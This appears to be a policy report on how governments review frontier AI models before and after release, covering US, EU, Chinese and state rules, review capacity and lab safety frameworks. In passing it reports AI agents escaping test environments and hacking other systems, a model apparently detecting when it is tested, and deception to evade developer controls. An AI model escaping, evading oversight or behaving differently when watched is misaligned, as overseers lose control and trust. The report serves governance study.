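The limit on employees' access could matter more than the review itself. Staff can use a model for weeks before the public sees it, so a rule that actually kept them out would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, three times the 10-day wait that annawang proposed as a starting point. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that earlier governance proposals tended to neglect internal use.

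Labs submit a nearly finished model, so staff may have been using earlier checkpoints for a long time before the restriction starts. The rule also gives labs a reason to stay out of the scheme, since a lab that volunteers loses full use of its best model for a month while its rivals keep theirs.

The reviews exclude open-weight models for practical reasons. The government can't easily hold a private review of a model that a Chinese company publishes, and American developers would complain if they alone had to go through one. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Open-weight developers don't necessarily welcome the exemption either. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

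Because the framework is secret, companies that weren't at the briefing don't know what they would be agreeing to and may not volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it.

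Keeping the cyber tests secret is reasonable, because labs could train their models on published questions. There is little reason to hide the rest of the process, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how to appeal, since publishing those details wouldn't reveal the tests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That overstates the order, since a lab can decline, but it is easier to understand after June, when a lab that declined had reason to wonder whether it would get another letter from the Commerce Department.

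### Releases since August, and the dispute with Britain

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. For a full 30-day review, the labs would have had to hand over the models on 2 and 4 August, before or on the day of the White House briefing. Any review under the finished framework was therefore probably shorter than 30 days or began before the companies had been briefed on the final rules. OpenAI offered Astra to selected customers first, which resembles the order's plan for trusted partners, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was following it.

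In late September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another explanation, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

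The request had some logic, because if a model can find flaws in American government networks, each additional tester slightly increases the risk that somebody steals or misuses it before the flaws are fixed. But the British institute had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for years, and making it wait would have lengthened the process. If the Americans took 30 days and the British institute then took eight, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5, testing would take 38 days instead of the 30 needed if both tested at the same time. A lab in a hurry would be tempted to save the eight days by skipping the British tests.

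On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode lasted little more than two weeks in public, but it showed how easily a voluntary check can be stopped. The British institute had no legal right to the models, so a request from another government was enough to shut it out.

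On 29 September, the White House presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. Ten days later, though, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

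### The European Union: a report at release, powers afterwards

The EU's AI Act does not require a lab to get approval to release a general-purpose model. The first duty, notifying the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk, comes well before release. The lab must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

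The Code of Practice sets a timetable for these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A lab that follows the Code runs lighter tests at set points during development and completes a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the European market. By the day of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and why the lab considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the report isn't ready, the lab can file a short interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one.

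The AI Office therefore often gets its main evidence on the day customers get the model, or up to three weeks later. This arrangement hardly delays the lab, and it requires someone at the company to sign off on a risk assessment before launch. But the AI Office will discover a poor assessment only after the model is in use.

The same system covers model updates. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a lab develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so calling an update a point release or giving it a new name doesn't change the lab's duties. If a planned change would undermine the reasons the lab gave for accepting the risk, the lab must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months.

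At OpenAI's 2026 pace, a lab releases about three top models in six months, so the regular update will usually come too late to matter. The duty to reassess after a significant change is more important, but the lab judges whether a change is significant, and a lab that wants to release quickly has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

The Code sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These are initial reports, and the lab can add details later.

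Since August 2026, the Commission has also had strong powers over models after release. It can demand documents and access to the model, which it can test itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can then require the lab to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American directive in June, a European recall would rest on powers written for AI models, and the lab would have a right to be heard. But the European process would be slower. The Act sets no deadline for investigations, and the AI Office's small evaluation team will struggle to examine many models in depth.

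The first big cases may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, the EU can investigate a harmful model only once customers have it, even though the Hugging Face breach came from a test. The Commission could still ask whether the labs' security and risk assessments for models already on sale were good enough.

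### China: filing before public launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any general chatbot. This is formally a filing, but the authorities can refuse it, and a service may not lawfully launch without it.

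The company first tests its own model. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document setting out how to do this. The company had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 of these questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard based on this document replaced it in November 2025.

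The provincial internet office examines the application before the national regulator does, and officials can also test the model. The older rules on algorithm filings give the authorities 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. The whole process for a generative AI service usually takes months, because officials ask for corrections and the time a company spends making them doesn't count towards such a limit.

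The regulator can act quickly when it chooses to. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, as did several competitors with theirs, only 16 days after the rules took effect. That is not a normal review time, because Baidu had introduced Ernie Bot to invited users in March and had been talking to officials for some time.

According to the regulator, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, or about 20 a month. By the end of March 2025, the total was 346. A company that builds a product on a model that has already completed the filing can use a simpler local registration. The system can therefore process many models, partly because it reviews the underlying service once rather than again for every app.

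These figures are weak evidence that other governments could review frontier models just as quickly. The Chinese tests mostly check content, and the first group of risks concerns political material that violates "core socialist values". Checking whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer takes much less work than finding out whether a model can break into a network. The system also does not cover the earlier stages of the cycle, because the rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

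### Bills that would go further

Neither US federal law nor the state laws in California and New York require a lab to get approval before releasing a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close to requiring it. The Act would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that deployed such a model without meeting the programme's requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This compute threshold would have the same weaknesses as the EU's, but unlike the 2026 order, the Act would make participation mandatory.

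A newer proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Civilian oversight would change who reviews the models and how much the public learns. A civilian agency would be easier to question than the NSA, but without a veto it would be no better able to stop a release.

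Some labs want stronger rules. OpenAI called the June order "an important step forward" and urged the government to build on it. The Decoder suspects a mixture of real concern and self-interest, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. The suspicion is reasonable, but a law isn't bad just because large labs would benefit from it. Congress could limit their advantage by exempting models well below the frontier and by paying for the tests. Open-weight models would be harder to deal with, because an approval requirement could keep American companies from offering a Chinese model but could not stop its developer from publishing it.

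## Whether release-by-release review can keep pace

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together released fifteen top models in the first eleven months of 2026, or about one every three weeks. A regulator that took a month to review each model would soon fall behind if it reviewed them one at a time, but it could keep up by reviewing several at once if it had enough staff.

### How many teams a regulator needs

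Suppose labs submit N models a year, each review takes S days, and the regulator has m teams that each handle one model at a time. The average load per team is:

load = N × S ÷ (365 × m)

If the load is above 1, models arrive faster than the teams can review them, and the backlog keeps growing. For example, fifteen releases a year at 30 days each require 450 days of work, so the regulator needs at least two teams, or at least four if each review takes 90 days.

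Those figures are averages, and releases cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic both released a top model on 5 February 2026, and in September they did so two days apart. The table shows what would have happened in 2026 if labs had submitted each top model on its release date and the regulator had started the year with no backlog. It leaves out one of the fifteen models, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Review time | Teams | Load per team | Models that queue | Longest wait before review |
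|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 1.23 | 13 | 112 days |
| 30 days | 2 | 0.62 | 3 | 16 days |
| 90 days | 3 | 1.23 | 11 | 83 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 0.92 | 4 | 26 days |
| 90 days | 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 13 days |

With one review team, Gemini 4 Carbon would have waited from November until March for its 30-day review to begin. A second team would have removed most of the queue. If reviews took 90 days, four teams would have been just enough on average, but a cluster of releases would still have left one lab waiting almost a month.

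Some models will also need a second review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 76% of priority drug applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures for 2024 in its *Performance Report to Congress*. If three in ten models needed a second full review, two teams would still be enough for 30-day reviews, but 90-day reviews would take five. Covering all seven labs in Segreto's count, which together release one flagship every eight days, would require at least four teams for 30-day reviews and twelve for 90-day ones.

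Even twelve teams would be a small agency, so staffing doesn't make review impossible. The harder question is whether the delay is worth it.

### Later releases, but just as many

A lab that releases six top models a year releases one about every 61 days, and a 30-day review takes up about half of that time. If the lab finishes models on days 0, 61 and 122, customers get them on days 30, 91 and 152. Each model reaches customers a month later, but the lab releases as many as before.

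With a 90-day review, the second model arrives on day 61, when the first still has 29 days of review left. Reviewers would often be examining a model whose successor was already finished. Running reviews in parallel would not slow the pace of releases, which would stay at six a year.

A rule that allowed each lab only one model under review at a time would reduce the number of models under review. If each review took 90 days, a lab that developed six models a year would get about four decisions a year, and each model would wait 29 days longer than the one before. A sensible lab would skip some models and submit only its newest. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each public release would then add about 3.5 points instead of 2.3, and reviewers could learn less about each new model from earlier test results.

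### What a delay costs

At a growth rate of 14 points a year on the index, a 30-day delay leaves the public with models that score about 1.2 points lower, and a 90-day delay about 3.5 points lower. A 1.2-point difference is within the margin of error of most scores on the index, while 3.5 points is about the gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Neither gap grows over time unless the delay also slows the lab's research.

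*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow or stop progress across the whole economy. A frontier model has far more uses than any one drug, but someone waiting for a new model can use the one from two months ago, while a patient waiting for a new drug may have no alternative. A delay would stop progress only if the regulator never reached a decision. The argument is stronger for an unusually large advance such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of the trend, though models like that also most need a review.

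How much a review delay hurts a lab depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. The median leading model keeps first place for 48 days. If its developer alone had to wait 30 days, the model would lead for only 18, and after a 90-day wait it would never lead. If every leading lab waits equally long, each model leads for as long as before, because the model that replaces it is delayed by the same amount.

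Labs outside the rule would gain ground, at least in publicly released models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly raised the concern in May that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead, according to Lawfare. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed models, so a 30-day delay would cut the gap by a third and a 90-day delay would roughly erase it.

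This overstates the loss, because an American lab can keep using its model for research during the review. Chinese labs that train on American models' outputs would also get those outputs later. Sacks's worry is more justified if the rule also restricts internal use, as the unpublished American framework reportedly does, or if lost sales leave labs with less money for chips.

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a 30-day window could also delay access to new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models.

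### What a delay buys

At the White House's request, OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported, so the public got the model about two weeks late. In those two weeks, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House denied that OpenAI had needed permission.

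It is unclear whether those tests made anyone safer, but the delay seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's schedule. The company's next top model came 56 days after the public release, its median interval for the year.

A jailbreak found by Amazon researchers prompted the 18-day ban on Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The ban led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks suspect requests. The classifier stopped the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

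Anthropic said, however, that this gave little protection, because even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the only exploit code the researchers had got from Fable 5.

Delaying a release can give a lab time to do more work on its safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. A month is evidently long enough for substantial work of this kind, and it is longer than any known period of outside testing.

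How much a delay helps with patching software depends largely on who has the model during it. Selected organisations had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got Fable 5, so they could look for flaws in their own software while most attackers had nothing comparable. If only government reviewers have the model, they can fix government systems, but most vulnerable software belongs to others. The June executive order gives trusted partners access only after the government's window, so the full 30 days contribute less to patching than their length suggests.

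As far as the public record shows, no one based the 30-day period on how long tests or patches take. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the cut from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials more sympathetic to the industry.

### How long drugs and aircraft take

Drug and aircraft regulators take much longer to review a product than anyone has proposed for AI models. The drug times below are for 2025, and the aircraft times come from *Airworthiness Certification*, a US Federal Aviation Administration page last updated in 2020.

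| Review | Time | Top models a lab would release meanwhile, at six a year |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, priority (median to approval) | 8 months | 4 |
| New drug, standard (median to approval) | 12 months | 6 |
| Amended aircraft type | 3 to 5 years | 18 to 30 |
| New aircraft type | 5 to 9 years | 30 to 54 |

Aircraft certification is no faster in Europe. EASA gives companies five years to show that a large aircraft meets the requirements, and it can extend that period, according to its *Aircraft certification*.

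Most of these years pass before the product is finished. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, but the aircraft first flew in January 2016, so Boeing had no finished aircraft to sell for the first four years. Drug regulators likewise follow clinical trials as they happen, long before a company applies for approval. A new drug or aircraft can also stay in use for decades, so a year's wait takes up a small part of its useful life. For a frontier model, a year's wait would be several times longer than the model's time as its lab's best product.

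The FDA shows that an agency can run many reviews in parallel. It made 3,691 decisions on applications submitted in the 2024 financial year and met its target of finishing 90% on time in every category. About 87% of those decisions concerned manufacturing changes to approved drugs, and only about 70 concerned novel drugs or biological products. This capacity is expensive. The FDA reports that its drug review programme supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in 2025, compared with the 36 people in the European AI Office's evaluation unit, and that companies paid $1.458 billion in fees towards the programme.

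Some drug reviews now approach the speed of AI releases. Under a pilot programme of "national priority vouchers", the FDA promises a decision one to two months after a company files a complete application, though it can take longer if it finds problems. Its staff talk to the company more during development so that less remains to settle at the end. The programme helped speed up patients' access to a multiple myeloma treatment that had cut deaths by 54% in a late-stage trial. But BioSpace reported in *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* that the reasons for choosing some other drugs remained unclear, and quoted a critic who said the agency's political leadership was making the decisions.

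Even under the voucher programme, the FDA mainly has to judge the results of trials that a company spent years running before it applied. In a 30-day review of a frontier AI model, testers often have to produce much of their evidence during the review.

AI regulators that are short of staff might copy aviation's approach. The FAA has more than 1,300 certification staff, and it also authorises some manufacturers' employees to carry out checks under its supervision. The 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming that an aircraft is safe because its review was long or its changes were small. The FAA describes the aircraft as a minor update of an earlier 737, spent five years reviewing it, and had its own experts test a new flight-control system called MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. A point release of an AI model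 can be dangerous for the same reason if reviewers assume it is safe because it resembles a familiar model, and overlook what changed.

### What an FDA for AI would need

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this kind of regulation for frontier AI, arguing that it already works for drugs and aircraft, but Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful.

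The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, which gives them a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. That incentive might be stronger for AI labs, since they would submit another model two months later.

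But the system works for drugs because the regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, can measure the likely harms, and can tell whether companies follow the rules for developing and testing it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions.

Test results for one version of an AI model may not hold for another, because developers and customers can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A drug, by contrast, is a fixed molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. Under the EU's rule, one large pre-training run makes one model. This gives regulators a legal definition, but they must still determine whether earlier tests apply after a model changes.

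The harms of AI are also harder to measure than those of drugs. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability from large samples. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and there may be harms that no one has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests of American financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model might behave better in tests than in use. This worry is more pressing now that GPT-6 Astra has shown signs of detecting when it is being tested.

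Finally, enforcement is difficult because a lab can develop a model in secret or in another country. An unreleased model is also more dangerous than a drug that fails its trials, because thieves can steal the model. But the largest training runs use enough chips and electricity for outsiders to notice, and Carpenter and Ezell thought high costs might keep the number of firms manageable. So far they have mostly been right, since three labs still account for most of the frontier.

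These are good reasons to doubt what an approval would prove, but most have little to do with speed. Giving reviewers 90 days instead of 30 would not supply the missing data on catastrophes or make a model easier to define.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. The American drug law of 1906 mostly let officials inspect and remove medicines already on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that new drugs worked until 1962. Regulators might learn from lighter AI rules in the same way, for example by collecting incident reports until they know which test results predict harm. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms could come before regulators have learned enough.

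### Would labs adapt to a predictable gate?

Drug companies plan around the FDA because they know roughly when it will decide. Silverman (2026), in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*, found that median review times in 2025 matched the agency's goals, which gave companies valuable predictability. AI labs have begun to get advice about planning around the government too. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), suggests that they consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules.

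The labs object more to surprise than to testing. OpenAI said it didn't want the process it went through with GPT-5.6 to become the long-term default. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, and offered staff to work alongside government testers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the present American system is worse in some ways, because under an established process officials would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals.

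A lab that expects a review can do much of it while the model would still be in the lab anyway. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement, so a 30-day review could have taken place in that period without delaying the announcement. A 90-day review would have delayed it by at least the remaining 48 days, unless reviewers had started on a much earlier version.

Labs can build a review into their schedules only if they can read the rules and know when the review applies. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published its framework. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that officials can suspend a company's main product with little notice.

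A regulator could therefore keep up with the leading labs' top models at the current speed if each review took 30 days. Two or three teams could handle that many releases, and a well-planned review might delay many of them by much less than a month. The claim that review is impossible is closer to the truth for 90-day reviews. A regulator could staff them, but they would regularly still be under way when the lab's next model arrived.

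A predictable review is also easier to game. A lab could submit an unfinished checkpoint to start the review period early, then keep training the model during the review. It could also release a large improvement as an update under the old name, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, though no review requirement existed then. The FDA limits this problem by requiring approval for major changes to approved drugs, and it aims to review manufacturing changes that need prior approval within four months. An AI regulator would have to be much quicker, perhaps by rerunning the automated tests on the final version and reopening the review only if the results had changed.

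## Oversight that does not depend on release dates

A review of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, long before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. To catch these problems, a regulator needs checks that are not tied to a release. It could test after a set amount of progress, ask for reports several times a year, supervise the whole company, put evaluators in its offices, or approve a range of changes in advance.

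### Testing by compute, capability or the calendar

In their first safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promised to test at set intervals. A safety framework describes which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do about the results. The labs measured the intervals in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half the compute for the same performance, adopting it counts as doubling the compute.

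| Lab | Framework | When the lab said it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | After a fourfold rise, or 6 months of accumulated post-training gains |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No fixed test interval; a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | After every doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
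| OpenAI | April 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model, and for internal agents that are a large advance |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | After every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | "Regularly", and after an exceptional jump |

The compute triggers were less demanding than they look. If training compute doubles every 6.3 months, the rate Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles every 3.4 months, quadruples every 7 and rises sixfold every 9. Each of these intervals is longer than the two months between top models today. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three-month rule would usually have come due before the compute trigger.

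Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter schedule would have pushed its staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The company had also finished one set of evaluations three days late. The argument about quality is fair, but the change came a month after o1-preview showed how much post-training could add. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lab's models gain seven points in six months, slightly more than OpenAI gained from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

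The February 2026 revision went further, replacing the test schedule with periodic Risk Reports and dropping Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic explained that test results near the danger thresholds had become ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Ambiguous results are a good reason to gather several kinds of evidence into one report. The other two reasons explain why Anthropic weakened the consequence of a bad result, but they have little to do with how often anyone should test.

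OpenAI's 2025 framework relied more on automated tests that the company could repeat quickly, because models were improving more often without a big new training run. But for most models, the framework also tied the full assessment to the release date again. When Google DeepMind announced the February 2025 version of its own framework, it concentrated on security and deceptive models and didn't explain why it had removed the numbers. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

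Google DeepMind's capability trigger is an alert threshold on its early-warning tests, set below the level the company considers dangerous so that it has time to respond. The gap between the two levels has to be at least as large as the improvement between one test and the next. A gap based on three months of average progress would have been too small for Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of the trend.

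To enforce triggers like these, a regulator would need the lab's training records and someone who can run quick tests on unfinished checkpoints. The main weakness so far is that the labs wrote the schedules themselves. All three abandoned their original intervals within two and a half years, partly for good reasons.

### Reports every few months

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and a justification for it within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially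 modified frontier model by the day of release.

Two of the law's duties don't depend on a release. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

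Both duties have gaps. The quarterly duty covers "any assessment", so a lab that has done few assessments can send very little. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. The breach might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

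New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, so most of the duties are similar. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The version legislators first passed would also have banned labs from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban.

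Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much a periodic report can reveal. The August 2026 edition disclosed the unreleased Model 2 and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It also disclosed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. A pre-release test of the model would probably have missed the problem, because the filters existed but Anthropic had not applied them to these conversations.

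Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he at first doubted the value of risk reports. The August report changed his mind because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. It is 186 pages long. If seven labs each wrote a report of that length every quarter, officials would have more than 5,000 pages to read a year.

A company that describes its own risks can also choose flattering words. Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outside reviewers can correct such wording. METR reviewed part of the February Risk Report in May and published two versions of its review, one of the text it originally received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

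Periodic reporting is slow, though. The August report covered the period up to 15 July and appeared 30 days later. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the cutoff. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later. If the July models had been dangerous, the outside warning would have come only after the next generation of products had been released.

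METR has also tried writing the periodic report itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included confidential facts only with the companies' approval. Because all the participants answer at about the same time, readers can compare labs without waiting for each to release something. But a lab that doesn't like the questions can decline to take part unless a law requires it to.

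### Regulating the company

METR calls its exercise "entity-based", meaning that it assesses a company instead of a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for designing a law this way. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than that on compute alone in 2025.

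Their argument starts from the difficulty of defining a model. A rule that applies to each new model must define what counts as new, but labs now make products by training existing models further, combining them and adding tools to them. The paperwork becomes unmanageable if every small change counts. If the rule covers only changes that meet general criteria for significance, it will probably leave out some changes that matter.

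Counting compute raises its own questions. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, somebody has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A lab might use a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then train a successor with it that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but that different states will answer them differently and labs will have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

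A trigger based on dangerous capabilities has another drawback. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A lab might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Both models might pass if they are tested separately.

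Some advocates of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare AI with banking. Nothing a drug manufacturer does after shipping a pill suddenly makes that pill riskier, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service that its developer runs, updates and monitors every day is more like the bank's product, at least while the model stays on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is more like the pill once the developer has published it.

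Under such a law, a lab would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or selling. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever the lab called it. This reporting is the most useful part of the proposal when development is fast, because it would cover models in internal use as well as those on sale. Somebody would still have to decide which gains are substantial, and the lab would usually be the first to decide.

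One objection is that a lab could split its spending between several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion by one of five to ten well-known firms would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the law would miss dangerous models built by smaller companies. If many developers behind the frontier could make a model that helps with biological weapons, supervising the largest ones would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this, and suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure. They still think the biggest firms would need their own rules, because the newest risks would appear there first. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the gap in coverage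 could matter soon after a dangerous ability appears at a large lab.

SB 53 is partly a law of this kind. A model's training compute brings its developer under the law, the developer's revenue determines how many duties it has, and some of those duties concern the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar mixture as a sensible intermediate step. Going further would require officials not only to test models but also to judge security, staff vetting and internal governance. The proposal also does not settle what a regulator could order a company to do. Its options range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants, with a chief risk officer who reports to the board in between.

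### Evaluators inside the lab

Officials who supervise a whole company need someone with inside access to it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools.

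OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and their terms differ from one another.

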